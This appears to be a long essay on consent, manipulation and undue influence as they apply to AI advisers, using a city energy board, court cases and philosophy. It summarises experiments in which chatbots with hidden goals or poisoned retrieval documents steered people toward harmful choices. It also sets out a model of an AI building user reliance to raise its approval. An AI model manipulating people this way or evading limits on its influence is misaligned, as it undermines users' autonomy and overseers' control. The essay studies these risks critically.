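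Suppose two surgeons both say "90 percent survive", one out of habit and the other because she has noticed that more patients sign when she does. The wording may sway both surgeons' patients equally. If that were enough to invalidate consent, hardly anyone would ever have consented to anything, since every description has some wording. But the second surgeon's preference for operating has affected the decision through her wording, and the patient had no chance to consider that preference. This gives her a small amount of control over the decision, and voluntariness is supposed to exclude control by another person. Both surgeons could reduce the problem by adding that 10 percent die and pointing out that the two figures describe the same risk.

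People accept much stronger nudges from public health policy than from a doctor. Many think a city may ban smoking in bars partly to make smoking less respectable and so encourage smokers to quit, but most would condemn a doctor who mocked a patient's smell for the same purpose. One possible explanation is that the doctor is supposed to respect a particular patient's decision, while the city is making a rule and does not claim that each smoker agreed to it. Although the energy board is a public body, an AI that asks it to approve a contract is in the doctor's position, because the supplier will later rely on the board's approval.

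### Whether honest argument needs consent

Even good arguments affect people in ways they do not control. Someone who understands a convincing proof cannot choose to keep disbelieving its conclusion. In *Asking before arguing?*, Stevens and Casey (2023) ask whether arguing with someone therefore requires her consent, since a change of belief may upset her plans or her sense of who she is. They reject a general requirement because they think argument has its own permission structure. But they find that this structure does not always operate, and that some arguments may need consent.

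It is wrong for a man to visit a grieving widow to explain why there is no afterlife when she may not want to hear it, even if his arguments are excellent and he does not manipulate her.

An AI makes such cases more likely because it can argue at any hour without tiring and can tailor its argument to each listener. By asking for a proposal, the energy board has invited the AI to argue for one in its papers and at its meetings, but not to send a member messages every evening about her late father's views on public utilities. The messages might contain only true and relevant points, but she would still have good reason to want the argument made in the meeting, where her colleagues could hear and answer it.

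### Experiments on AI systems that steer choices

Salvi and colleagues' experiment with sponsored books showed that a chatbot can change what people pick. Other researchers have tested whether an AI can get people to choose something bad for them.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o, a leading model of the time. Each participant considered three imaginary situations. Some were about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others were about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that did not exist and one with a low initial price and expensive subscription fees. Participants rated the options, talked to the AI for at least ten turns, and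 rated them again.

The neutral version tried to help. A second version had a hidden goal: its instructions awarded 100 points if the participant came to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
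| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: found the AI helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional problems: found the AI helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8 percent with the neutral version and 62.3 percent with the hidden goal. The reported effect size, a Cohen's h of 0.68, fits the figures in the table. Cohen's h measures the difference between two percentages, with 0.5 counting as medium and 0.8 as large.

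The list of tactics made little difference. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to do harm. This slightly overstates the result, because the version without the list also knew the participant's personality traits and had instructions to consider the related weaknesses. The neutral version is also an imperfect comparison, since more than a quarter of purchasing decisions got worse after people talked to it. And nobody stood to lose any money. Still, most people who talked to an AI working against them found it helpful, so asking approvers whether the AI helped them would be a poor test of manipulation.

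In a German experiment, participants chose between two investment providers and earned more real money for better choices (University of Bayreuth, 2026). One provider was always cheaper overall, though this was not immediately obvious. Some participants decided alone, and others had advice from a chatbot, a bank's chatbot or a human. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports that a chatbot promoting the better provider increased the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, while a chatbot promoting the worse one reduced that share by almost 30 points. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people, but significantly less. The bank's chatbot had just as much influence as the other chatbot, even though people knew of the bank's interest.

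The people the chatbot misled made a mistake about costs. It cannot have helped them discover what they really valued, because one fund was better whatever their tastes. The result for the honest chatbot also matters, because a city that kept AI away from its board would lose a good source of advice along with a dangerous one.

People may also make worse decisions when someone else has tampered with the AI. *The Illusion of Choice* tested assistants that look up documents before answering. The researchers planted misleading documents and instructed the assistants to reframe the evidence they found. In an artificial task with known right answers, this lowered the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points. When people left the decision to an AI agent, accuracy fell by up to 28 points. A second AI might therefore be a useful check on the energy board's papers, but the same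 planted documents could mislead it too.

Tailored explanations are harder to judge. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, warn that an explanation written to match a person's criteria can steer her, especially if it is inaccurate but plausible. But good advisers also try to address what a client cares about. If a board member cares most about hospitals, the AI should tell her how the contract affects them. The AI would misuse the information it has about her if it described every clause as a benefit to hospitals just to get her vote.

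### Manipulation without a manipulator

The chatbots in the first two experiments promoted bad options because researchers had set them up to. An AI can also steer people when nobody has asked it to. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study in which people were 32 percent more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The researchers attribute the difference to a positive framing that language models introduce when they summarise.

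Accounts of manipulation that require intention have trouble with messages selected by algorithms. Suppose a company lets an algorithm test thousands of messages and keep those that make people stay on its website. The algorithm may end up using guilt trips and false urgency, although no one at the company chose them or even knows about them. One could say that no manipulation has occurred because no one intended it, but the people who receive the messages still face the same pressure. One could instead say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that the designers did because they took too little care. Even among humans, intention may matter less than it seems. Kate Manne describes a woman who makes neglectful relatives feel guilty by giving them extravagant presents, perhaps without consciously wanting to.

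The difficulty affects how people classify the risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, puts "influence and manipulation" under malicious use and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks. A summary that is unintentionally too optimistic does not fit easily under malicious use, though it can affect a decision as much as a deliberate sales pitch. The border between persuasion and manipulation is also unclear, and philosophers have not agreed even on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

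Whether an AI has manipulated people is hard to judge from effects alone, without considering intentions. In an experiment, researchers who know which fund is cheaper can check whether people chose worse after talking to the AI. The energy board, however, is voting partly because nobody knows whether the contract is a good idea. If manipulation required bad effects, an AI that tricked the members into approving a contract that turned out well would not count as manipulative. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, objects to this kind of excuse, since influence with a good aim can still use manipulative means. A large effect on people's choices also proves little by itself, because honest information can have one too, as it did in Bayreuth.

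A better account is based on how the system came to say what it said. If the AI submits whichever of several summaries the board's members are most likely to approve, it has selected that summary for its effect on the vote, whether or not it has anything like a wish. If it had submitted the summary that the city's engineers rated most accurate, the board might have received exactly the same text, but that text would not have been chosen to serve the supplier's interest. This account keeps what is useful in Klenk's idea of indifference to reasons without requiring anyone to know whether software can be indifferent.

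A strict version of the process account would count nearly everything a chatbot writes as manipulative, because developers train most chatbots partly on what people like. A more reasonable test is whether anything in the process favoured accuracy when accuracy and approval conflicted. The process may also be too long to judge from any one message. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that chatbots acting as companions often do harm through the pattern of an exchange, while each reply looks kind and appropriate. A reviewer who read only the final summary would miss months of conversations in which the AI had taught a member to distrust the chief engineer.

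The city would therefore need the instructions the AI worked under, the drafts it rejected, and a record of its conversations with members. Effects on the members would still be useful evidence. Before the vote, the lawyers could give the members a second summary of the same terms, written by someone who opposed the contract. Members who had responded only to the first summary's wording might change their minds. If most members still wanted the contract and could say why, the first summary's wording probably had not controlled their decision, even if the AI had chosen it to do so.

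## Undue influence: how courts treat consent given to someone trusted

A second summary can help a board member who was responding to the wording of the first, but it may not help one who has relied on the AI for years and would approve whatever it recommended. Courts have long dealt with people who agree to something because of who proposed it, such as a client who gives his solicitor a house. The doctrine of undue influence lets a person undo a gift or contract that someone obtained by misusing a position of influence over them.

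A person can prove undue influence in two ways. To prove actual undue influence, she shows directly what the other party did, for example that he harassed her until she signed. To prove presumed undue influence, she shows that she trusted him and that the transaction is hard to explain, and the court infers undue influence unless he gives a good explanation. Advisers rarely need to harass someone who trusts them completely, so the presumption matters more in their case.

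### Miss Allcard's railway stock

In 1868 a London vicar introduced Miss Allcard, who was 26, to an Anglican sisterhood that worked among the poor. Her wealthy father died the same year and left her money. She joined the sisterhood, took a vow of poverty and accepted a rule of obedience. She needed the Mother Superior's consent to seek outside advice, and she gave the Mother Superior money and railway stock. She left in 1879 and sued in 1885, in *Allcard v Skinner*, to recover £10,171, which the legal scholar Craig Allen (2022) puts at about £1.35 million in 2020 money.

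The trial judge decided for the Superior. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that the evidence showed Miss Allcard was unusually intelligent and knew exactly what she had done. Her brother, a barrister, had advised her before some of the early gifts.

The Court of Appeal considered only two gifts of stock from 1874, and thought the trial judge had paid too much attention to how she first joined. It focused on her position when she made each gift, and by 1874 she was living under the rule of obedience. The judges found that nobody had put pressure on her and that the Superior had kept nothing for herself, but still held that the Superior had failed to show the gifts were free of influence. Lord Justice Cotton explained that courts act in such cases on public policy, to stop people from abusing relationships of influence, and not because the recipient has done wrong.

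Australian judges have applied this strictly. Craig Allen describes a follower of Hare Krishna who gave her family home, worth $87,000, to the founders of a religious community. They had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood their teaching on giving. The court found undue influence anyway, largely because the gift was so large and unwise.

### The presumption, step by step

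The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, restated the law in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001). It decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had pledged her share of the family home to a bank as security for her husband's business debts. Lord Nicholls gave the main opinion.

The person who wants to undo the transaction must first show that the other party had influence over her. Courts assume this influence between parent and child, guardian and ward, trustee and beneficiary, solicitor and client, doctor and patient, and religious adviser and follower, and will not hear evidence to the contrary. In any other relationship, she has to prove that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or depended on him in a similar way. Courts do not assume influence between husband and wife, because there is nothing strange about a wife giving her husband a large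 benefit.

She must then show that the transaction calls for an explanation. Under the test from Miss Allcard's case, a gift does so if it is too large to put down to friendship, charity or other ordinary motives. Nicholls thought it would be ridiculous for courts to suspect every Christmas present a child gives a parent. A wife's guarantee of her husband's debts does not usually call for an explanation either, since the family may live off his business. Craig Allen finds this requirement arguably unprincipled, because someone who abuses trust to get a small gift has behaved just as badly as someone who does so to get a large one.

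If she proves both points, the other party must produce evidence that she decided freely and knew what she was doing. The worse the transaction was for her, the better his explanation must be. Evidence that she understood the transaction is not enough, because a person can fully understand a gift and still make it under someone's influence.

If he fails, the transaction is voidable, which means it stands until she has it set aside. She can lose the right to do so by confirming the transaction, leading others to rely on it, or waiting so long that she appears to have accepted it (Faraoni, 2024, *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology*). Miss Allcard got nothing back because she had waited six years after leaving the sisterhood.

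### What an independent adviser must do

A bank cannot know what a husband says to his wife at home, and Nicholls thought it would be intrusive and expensive to make banks find out. Instead, whenever a bank knows that a wife is guaranteeing her husband's debts, it must take reasonable steps to see that she understands what she is risking. Most banks do this by asking a solicitor to confirm in writing that he has advised her.

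The wives' lawyers called this system a charade. They said that the advice was often perfunctory and that the banks knew it. Nicholls kept the system but set out what a solicitor must do before he confirms anything:

- explain why the bank wants him involved, which is to stop her from disputing the guarantee later
- explain the documents and what they could cost her, including her home and possible bankruptcy
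- go through the seriousness of the risk, including the size of the loan, the limit of her liability, the bank's power to change the terms without asking her, and what else could repay the debt
- tell her that she has a choice and that the decision is hers alone
- ask whether she wants to go ahead, or would rather he negotiated better terms

The solicitor must advise the wife in person, in plain language and without her husband in the room. The bank must send him the financial information he needs, and if it refuses, he must not confirm to the bank that he has advised her. If he thinks the guarantee is a bad idea, he should tell her, but he cannot veto it. However, he should stop acting for her if she is obviously being grievously wronged.

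The rules give up some protection to limit cost. The wife's solicitor may also be her husband's, provided the solicitor sees no conflict of interest and she agrees. If the solicitor advises her badly, she can sue him, but the bank can usually still enforce the guarantee. Another of the judges, Lord Bingham, accepted that the procedure would nearly eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but would only reduce the risk that he had coerced her. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, the procedure secures effective consent and makes autonomous authorisation more likely. British lenders still follow these rules, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Undue influence and joint borrowers* (2025).

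### When good advice changes nothing

Ms Thorne, a 36-year-old from Eastern Europe with almost no money, met Mr Kennedy through a website for potential brides. He was a 67-year-old Australian property developer with at least $18 million. In 2007 she moved to Australia to marry him. Ten days before the wedding, when her family was already in the country and her dress was made, he took her to a solicitor to discuss a prenuptial agreement she had not seen, and waited outside in the car.

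The solicitor, Ms Harrison, was independent, specialised in family law and gave accurate advice. Under the agreement, Ms Thorne would get nothing if the couple separated within three years and $50,000 if they separated later without children. Harrison told her not to sign, and Thorne understood her to say it was the worst agreement Harrison had ever seen. Kennedy had said there would be no wedding unless she signed. Thorne signed four days before the wedding and signed a nearly identical agreement afterwards, again against Harrison's advice.

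The couple separated in 2011. In *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), the High Court of Australia set both agreements aside. Five of the seven judges relied on both undue influence and unconscionable conduct, which means taking unfair advantage of someone's special disadvantage. Barnett notes in *Thorn in the Side of Prenuptial Agreements?* that the other two relied only on unconscionable conduct. The majority did not presume undue influence between engaged partners, because engagements vary so much, but accepted the trial judge's direct finding that Ms Thorne believed she had no choice. If the relationship ended, she would have no job, visa, home or community.

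The majority held it was enough that Kennedy's will had left Thorne's judgment well below normal, even if he did not control her completely. Harrison's advice helped Thorne's case, because it is hard to find an ordinary motive for signing an agreement that one's own solicitor calls the worst she has seen.

So independent advice can leave a person informed but still dependent. Harrison could explain the agreement to Ms Thorne, but could not give her a visa or somewhere to live. Some money of her own and a few more months might have made her freer than a second legal opinion would. Similarly, an outside engineer's warning may be little use to a city that can no longer run its grid without the supplier.

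### A refusal of blood and a change to a form

On 5 July 1992 a woman known as Miss T, 34 weeks pregnant and ill after a road accident, told hospital staff that she did not want a blood transfusion. Her mother was a Jehovah's Witness, but Miss T was not. According to *Re T (Adult: refusal of medical treatment)*, a case summary from PolyU, a Hong Kong university, she was in considerable pain and had been alone with her mother shortly before. Her baby was stillborn, and she became unconscious and needed blood. Her father and the baby's father asked a court whether the hospital could give her a transfusion.

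In *Re T* (1992), the first judge allowed doctors to give a woman a transfusion she had refused. The Independent's *Decision on treatment did not cover emergency* reported the judge's reasoning that she had been able to decide, but her refusal did not cover this emergency. The Court of Appeal also allowed the transfusion, and held that her mother's influence had undermined the refusal. Lord Donaldson said that doctors must consider whether a patient has really decided for herself or is only saying what will satisfy someone else. He thought that a tired patient in pain would find it harder to resist persuasion, and that a parent's persuasion could be especially powerful. Patients may take even strong advice from their families, as long as they still make the decision.

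*Centre for Reproductive Medicine v U* (2002) had a different result. Mr U had agreed in writing that a clinic could keep and use his sperm if he died. He withdrew that permission after a nurse there asked him to change the form. After he died, his widow argued that he had given in to pressure because the couple needed the clinic's treatment. The judge accepted that the nurse had influenced him but did not think she had overborne his will, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The withdrawal stood, so the clinic could not use the sperm.

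The main difference was the patients' ability to resist. Miss T was ill, in pain and going into labour, and had just been with the person whose religion she had grown up in. Mr U was a healthy, educated man discussing a form with a nurse. Although the judges did not put it that way, the possible consequences may also have mattered, because a court that wrongly upheld Miss T's refusal would have let her die.

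Neither court presumed undue influence, although doctor and patient are on the list of protected relationships. Both asked whether the patient's will had been overborne, which is much harder to prove. If the clinic had had to show that Mr U decided freely, his widow's case would have been stronger, because he depended on the clinic and its employee had asked for the change.

### Signs of over-persuasion

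Donald Odorizzi, a California schoolteacher, resigned in 1964 after police arrested him on charges of homosexual activity. He said he had gone about forty hours without sleep when the school superintendent and the principal came to his apartment. They told him to resign at once or they would dismiss him and publicise the case. After the criminal charges were dropped, he asked for his job back. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California appeal court let him sue for undue influence.

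The court listed signs that persuasion has become excessive:

- discussing the matter at an unusual or inappropriate time
- completing it in an unusual place
- insisting on finishing at once
- heavy emphasis on the bad consequences of delay
- several persuaders against one person
- no adviser on the weaker side
- telling the person that there is no time to consult one

No one sign is decisive, but a combination may be.

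Some of these signs of undue influence mean less when the persuader is an AI. People often talk to assistants late at night and in bed, so an unusual time or place proves little. The number of persuaders can also be hard to tell, because several AI agents could press one user while appearing to be a single assistant. False urgency and discouraging outside advice remain good signs, and a record of the conversation would show both.

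Cost can also prevent people from bringing good claims. California and some other states have responded with new presumptions of undue influence, a separate civil claim for elder abuse, and larger remedies when someone acts in bad faith. In a set of nearly 7,000 recent California probate and trust cases, people who used the newer law recovered a larger share of the most they could have won than people who relied only on the traditional doctrine. Results had no meaningful link to how the parties were related to the person who had died, which counts against the old suspicion that judges and juries use the doctrine to favour families. These figures cover only disputes that someone took to court. The reforms also allow people to bring the same dispute twice, once in probate and once as elder abuse.

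### Who holds the influence when an AI advises

Courts have generally applied the doctrine of undue influence to dealings between humans. Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, point out that AI is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans define. An assistant's lack of intentions does not necessarily defeat a claim, because Lord Justice Cotton's reasoning does not depend on wrongdoing. In a later appeal, reported in Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, a recipient lost even though nobody had alleged that she did anything wrong.

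A court would still need a person or company to hold responsible. The best candidate is usually the deployer, the company that offers the assistant to users, because it invites their trust, chooses the assistant's instructions and keeps the records. The developer that trained the underlying model may never deal with those users. Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, would place duties of loyalty on the deployer. These duties would cover only what the system took on for the user, and the deployer could not disclaim them in its terms of service.

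The influencer need not profit personally. The Mother Superior kept nothing for herself, and Miss T's mother had nothing to gain financially from her daughter's refusal. *Etridge* adds that the influenced person need not have suffered a loss, although a court is unlikely to presume undue influence if nothing about the transaction looks odd. An assistant that steers people towards a bad product because of a flaw in its training could therefore be a source of undue influence even if its deployer earns nothing from the sale. However, a buyer who wants her money back must recover it from whoever received it.

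In *AI-enabled manipulative techniques*, Faraoni argues that the doctrine misses much of what AI can do. His main concern is systems that study people and steer them without their noticing. On his account, people cannot have a relationship of trust with something they do not perceive, and such a system learns their weaknesses from data, whereas a parent or solicitor learns them through the relationship. Most of the resulting purchases are also too small to call for an explanation. He wants courts to consider a person's motive for entering a contract, which English law treats as irrelevant, and to treat contracts that result from such manipulation as invalid. He notes that the EU has banned some AI manipulation, but the ban does not apply in the UK.

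His first argument is convincing for a website that silently rearranges its offers, but much weaker for an assistant that someone has consulted every day for two years. She knows she is talking to it, and may have told it more about her money than she has told her family. His point about small purchases applies to both the website and the assistant.

### Moving savings on an assistant's recommendation

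Suppose Helen, a retired teacher, has £200,000 in savings. For two years she has used a financial company's AI assistant to handle her tax, her pension and her letters to the bank, and she has recently stopped checking its work. It recommends that she put £190,000 into a property fund that charges 3 percent a year and allows no withdrawals for seven years. The terms of service mention that the fund pays the company a commission. Helen agrees the same evening.

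If she later wanted to undo the investment, she would first have to prove that she trusted the assistant with her financial affairs, since no court has put AI assistants on the list of protected relationships. Her conversations with it would be good evidence, because they might show that at first she questioned its calculations and asked for other options, and later replied only "yes, do that".

She would then have to show that the investment calls for an explanation. Nearly all her savings have gone into one expensive fund that she cannot leave, and she may need the money for care. If she had put £500 into the same fund, or moved the £190,000 into an ordinary savings account that paid more interest, a court would probably see nothing to explain.

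The burden would then pass to the company to show that Helen's choice was her own. Evidence that she understood the fees would help but would not be enough. A record that she had discussed the fund with an independent adviser, rejected the assistant's first suggestion or taken a month to decide would be much better evidence. Messages saying that the offer closed at midnight, or that an adviser would only confuse her, would count heavily against the company.

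The harder question is whether the fund must return Helen's money, because it received the investment but did not advise her. Courts are more reluctant to undo a transaction because of a third party's influence when the recipient gave value in return. In *Etridge* the banks were at risk only because they knew that wives who guarantee their husbands' debts may be under pressure. Nicholls thought the principle should extend to other relationships of trust, and an earlier court had applied it to a junior employee who pledged her flat for her employer's overdraft. A fund that pays assistants to find it customers arguably knows more about the risk of undue influence than a bank that accepts a wife's guarantee. If the fund paid no commission and had never heard of the assistant, Helen would have a much weaker case against it.

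Helen would also need to act in time. The court counted Miss Allcard's delay from when she left the sisterhood, and by the same reasoning Helen's should count from when she stopped relying on the assistant. If Helen found out about the commission, took advice and then kept the investment for six years, she would probably lose.

### A second AI as the independent adviser

Helen might ask another AI about the fund before investing. An old English case that Nicholls quotes in *Etridge* requires the adviser to be free of any taint from the relationship and to explain clearly what the act is and what it will lead to. A second copy of the same assistant would fail that test. A model from another developer might pass it if it earned nothing from the fund, worked from the original documents and had not seen the first assistant's summary. It could explain the fees and tell Helen she was free to refuse.

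A second AI would still lack some of what makes a solicitor's advice reliable. Nicholls allowed solicitors to act for both husband and wife because a solicitor owes professional duties to the wife alone while advising her, and she can sue him if he fails. An AI cannot owe these duties, though its deployer might. Two models that learned from similar data could also make the same mistake, and their agreement would then look more reassuring than it should. For an investment of this size, a second AI would be useful for preparing questions for a human adviser.

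Ms Thorne's case suggests also checking whether Helen could act on the advice, whoever gives it. If she would feel lost without the first assistant and feared that its service would get worse if she declined, better information about the fund would not make her free to refuse.

### When reliance grows with use

Courts examine a relationship after something has gone wrong, while *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, August 2026) models mathematically how an adviser could build up influence in the first place. The AI in the model can only give advice, which many people would consider safe because the user can always ignore it. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. It is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she cannot work out the route herself.

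The model represents her reliance as a number ε between 0 and 1. In each round she does what the advice says with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance then changes according to

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where δ is how quickly reliance fades and η is how much the latest message builds it. A flattering message might have a high η, and a plain answer has an η of zero.

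In each round, the AI receives a reward equal to the user's approval. Users who rely on it more second-guess it less, so approval rises with ε. A message that builds reliance is slightly less helpful and lowers approval now, but it raises approval in every later round. Oberman proves that the later gains outweigh the initial loss if the AI gives enough weight to the future.

In his worked example, a reliance-building message loses the AI 0.1 units of approval and raises a new user's reliance by 0.01. The added reliance increases approval by 0.01 units in every later round, and each round counts for 5 percent less than the one before, so the AI needs 15 later rounds to recover the loss. If the system wipes its memory and the user's reliance returns to zero after 15 rounds, only 14 rounds remain after the first message, and the AI does best by answering plainly throughout. With sessions of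 16 rounds, building reliance is the better strategy. If the relationship never resets, the AI keeps building reliance until the user follows it about 47 percent of the time.

So we can learn little about a long relationship from a safety check at launch. The AI might have no influence on the first day and a great deal a year later, without ever sending a message that an inspector would object to. The trial judge in Miss Allcard's case made a similar mistake by concentrating on how she joined the sisterhood. A fixed limit on reliance would restrict how much control the user could lose from then on, and a short enough interval between resets would remove the AI's incentive to build reliance. Neither would restore the control the user had already lost, and both would make a helpful assistant less useful.

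These results depend on strong assumptions. The AI plans perfectly for approval, reliance is a single number, and in the worked example reliance does not fade within a session. Oberman chose the figures to illustrate the theory and did not measure them in real users. The model also assumes that the user either obeys the advice or ignores it. This leaves out people who use the advice to think for themselves, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and then picks a third road. It also leaves out the skill that users lose by not practising, which a reset would not restore.

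The energy board could set its own limit by having the city's engineers prepare every third proposal without the AI and comparing how closely members questioned each kind. The AI must not be able to talk the city out of this limit. Oberman warns that the people who enforce such limits may be users themselves. If officials asked the AI whether the engineers' proposals were still worth the money, they would be giving it a say in how much influence it had.

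## Consent that rests on preferences someone else shaped

The AI in Oberman's model changes how much a user relies on it. An adviser could also change what the user wants, and that change might last after she stopped listening to it. Suppose Ruth, a member of the energy board, spent two years getting her news about the grid from an assistant made by the AI's supplier. At first she cared about low bills, reliable power and keeping the grid under public control. The assistant reported nearly everything in minutes of lost power, and she gradually came to think only reliability mattered. She stopped using it a year ago. Now she reads the contract, understands who would control the grid, knows she is free to refuse, and votes yes.

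Ruth meets all four validity conditions, because they concern her situation when she votes. Lawyers who searched the contract papers for manipulation would find none. Undue influence would be hard to prove, since she no longer depends on the assistant. Yet the supplier benefits from a preference that its product helped create.

### Enoch on adaptive preferences

Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person forms it in response to what she can and cannot have. The standard example is the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) asks when consent based on such a preference still counts.

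Enoch starts with a teenager who wants to compose great music, finds that she lacks the talent, and studies philosophy instead. If she only prefers philosophy to law, as she always has, her preference is not adaptive. It is adaptive if she persuades herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer, without having learned anything new about either career. Enoch compares this to believing that the number of stars is even because someone has offered money for the belief. Even so, she may be happier, and he thinks the preference is still hers, so that if she lets someone take her instruments, that person has not stolen them.

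Enoch reaches a different conclusion about a woman who goes hungry and prefers to, in a society where wives commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's influential view is that a desire is a person's own if she also wants to have it and to act on it. This woman may endorse her preference completely, but Enoch thinks her endorsement could show how deep the oppression goes. He also thinks another woman's choice to go hungry for her husband could be her own if she made it out of love, in a society that expected nothing of the kind, so the trouble is not what the first woman wants.

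Enoch therefore looks at how the preference came about. He argues that a preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice towards the person shaped it, and that it is less autonomous the more serious the injustice and the larger its role. If someone had lied to the music lover about her prospects, her permission to take the instruments might lack the full force of consent, even if the person taking them had not told the lie.

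She still has the final say, and outsiders often cannot tell an adapted preference from a sensible choice among bad options. A woman may become a man's third wife because her community treats unmarried women worse. Taking that option away would only add to the harm. But she has consented to marrying him rather than staying single, not to having only those two options.

On this account, whether Ruth's preference is her own would depend on whether the supplier wronged her. It probably did if it designed the reports to change her priorities. If its engineers only reported the figure they had, it is hard to identify an injustice. Enoch accepts that it would be circular to call the influence unjust merely because it made her less autonomous. He also says that injustice is only one source of the problem, so he could find some other fault with her preference, but he would need a further argument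 to show that.

### Pettigrew on how the preference formed

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a finer test in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, a September 2026 post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association). He argues that even when people form a preference under unjust pressure, whether it can support valid consent depends on how they formed it.

In Pettigrew's first case, a guest admires an ornament and the host offers it as a gift. Her family punished her whenever she sought anything for herself, so she now always wants other people to have what they want. The preference is genuine and she endorses it. Pettigrew thinks the guest would still do something wrong by taking the ornament, though less wrong than if he had threatened her.

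In the second case, a patient has an illness that will leave him unable to work. He agrees to experimental surgery that might cure him or kill him. His school, his parents and every film he has seen have taught him that only productive lives are worth living. Pettigrew suggests that his consent is not completely effective either.

The third case is about Holt, who has never wanted children. Society penalises childless people, Holt's partner adds to the pressure, and Holt agrees to have a child to make it stop. Holt then comes to see imaginative play, which used to look dull and repetitive, as part of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew considers that consent fully effective.

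All three preferences began with unjust pressure. The host became selfless to protect herself, since someone who really has the preferences her family demands will never slip up and get punished. The patient drew a conclusion from one-sided information. Holt spent years paying attention to an actual child. According to Pettigrew, threats leave a person little room to decide what to want. One-sided information may leave room, but it removes resources for deciding, such as other ways of thinking. A person who is forced into contact with something but left to make up their own mind about it keeps much more of both the room and the resources.

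This would also explain an exception Enoch makes. He imagines a kidnapper who locks a man in a room for years with little besides a piano. After his release, the man still loves playing. Enoch thinks this love is the man's own, although the crime helped to cause it, but admits that he cannot fully say why. On Pettigrew's account, it would be his own because the kidnapper left him to find out whether he liked playing.

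Holt's case may be less clear than Pettigrew makes it. Resenting one's child for eighteen years would be miserable, and Holt's partner is still there. Holt may have come to enjoy parenthood partly because the alternative was unbearable, which is close to how the host became selfless. Real preferences probably have several causes, and the person may not know which mattered most.

### Influence that is gradual and well meant

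Pettigrew discusses only unjust pressure, but we can apply his two requirements, room and resources, to Ruth without first deciding whether anyone wronged her.

She had plenty of room, since nobody punished her for caring about public control and she could have closed the assistant at any time. But she was short of resources, because for two years her main source of news covered little besides reliability. That puts her nearer to the surgery patient than to Holt, though her case is much milder because she also had colleagues, newspapers and voters to listen to. If the supplier's engineers meant well, they would be less to blame, but she would still have lacked the missing points of view.

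Suppose the assistant had instead encouraged her to spend a week in the control room and to visit families who had lost power in winter. She might have ended up with the same priorities, and they would look much more like her own. But whoever arranges the visits also chooses what she pays attention to. If she met the families but never the residents who feared losing control of the grid, she would have paid close attention to only one side of the issue. Attention can make a preference someone's own only if she also attends to the things that might have put her off, just as Holt's example of the child includes the tantrums as well as the games.

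One worry is that hardly anyone would pass, because parents, schools and newspapers all select what people hear, usually with good intentions. Enoch faces a similar objection, that many preferences will turn out less than fully autonomous if injustice is common. He replies that this is sad but plausible, and that autonomy comes in degrees. That answer is reasonable in philosophy but doesn't much help a city that has to decide whether a vote counts. The city could limit its inquiry to influence from the party that wants the approval. Other influences may have shaped Ruth's values more deeply, but the supplier should not be able to rely on her approval if it shaped the values behind it.

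### Choices that change the chooser

Sometimes the decision itself changes what a person values. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what only that experience can teach her about what it is like, and also changes her core preferences. Her main example is having a first child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the imaginary example of becoming a vampire. A person considering either experience cannot know what it will be like or assume that she will judge the result by her current values.

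Some philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood. Paul answers that such a person may already have been transformed. Agnes Callard argues that people often work towards new values on purpose, as when a beginner studies wine in the hope of coming to appreciate it. The beginner is pursuing the new value herself, even though she has only a dim idea of it. If Ruth had asked the assistant to help her think more like an engineer, she would have helped bring about the change.

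Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggests making such decisions more gradually and keeping a way back, as a couple does by living together before they marry. For the energy board, that would mean a short trial with an easy exit. This is sensible, but small steps can also transform people. In one of Paul's examples, a smile leads to coffee, then dinner, and decades later two people have changed in ways neither could have imagined, although no single step was transformative. A city that renewed a one-year trial nine times might end up with different priorities from those it began with, without deciding to change them. Before the first trial, the board could write down what would make it stop. Later members could still reject those standards, but they would at least notice that they were doing so.

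### Being glad afterwards

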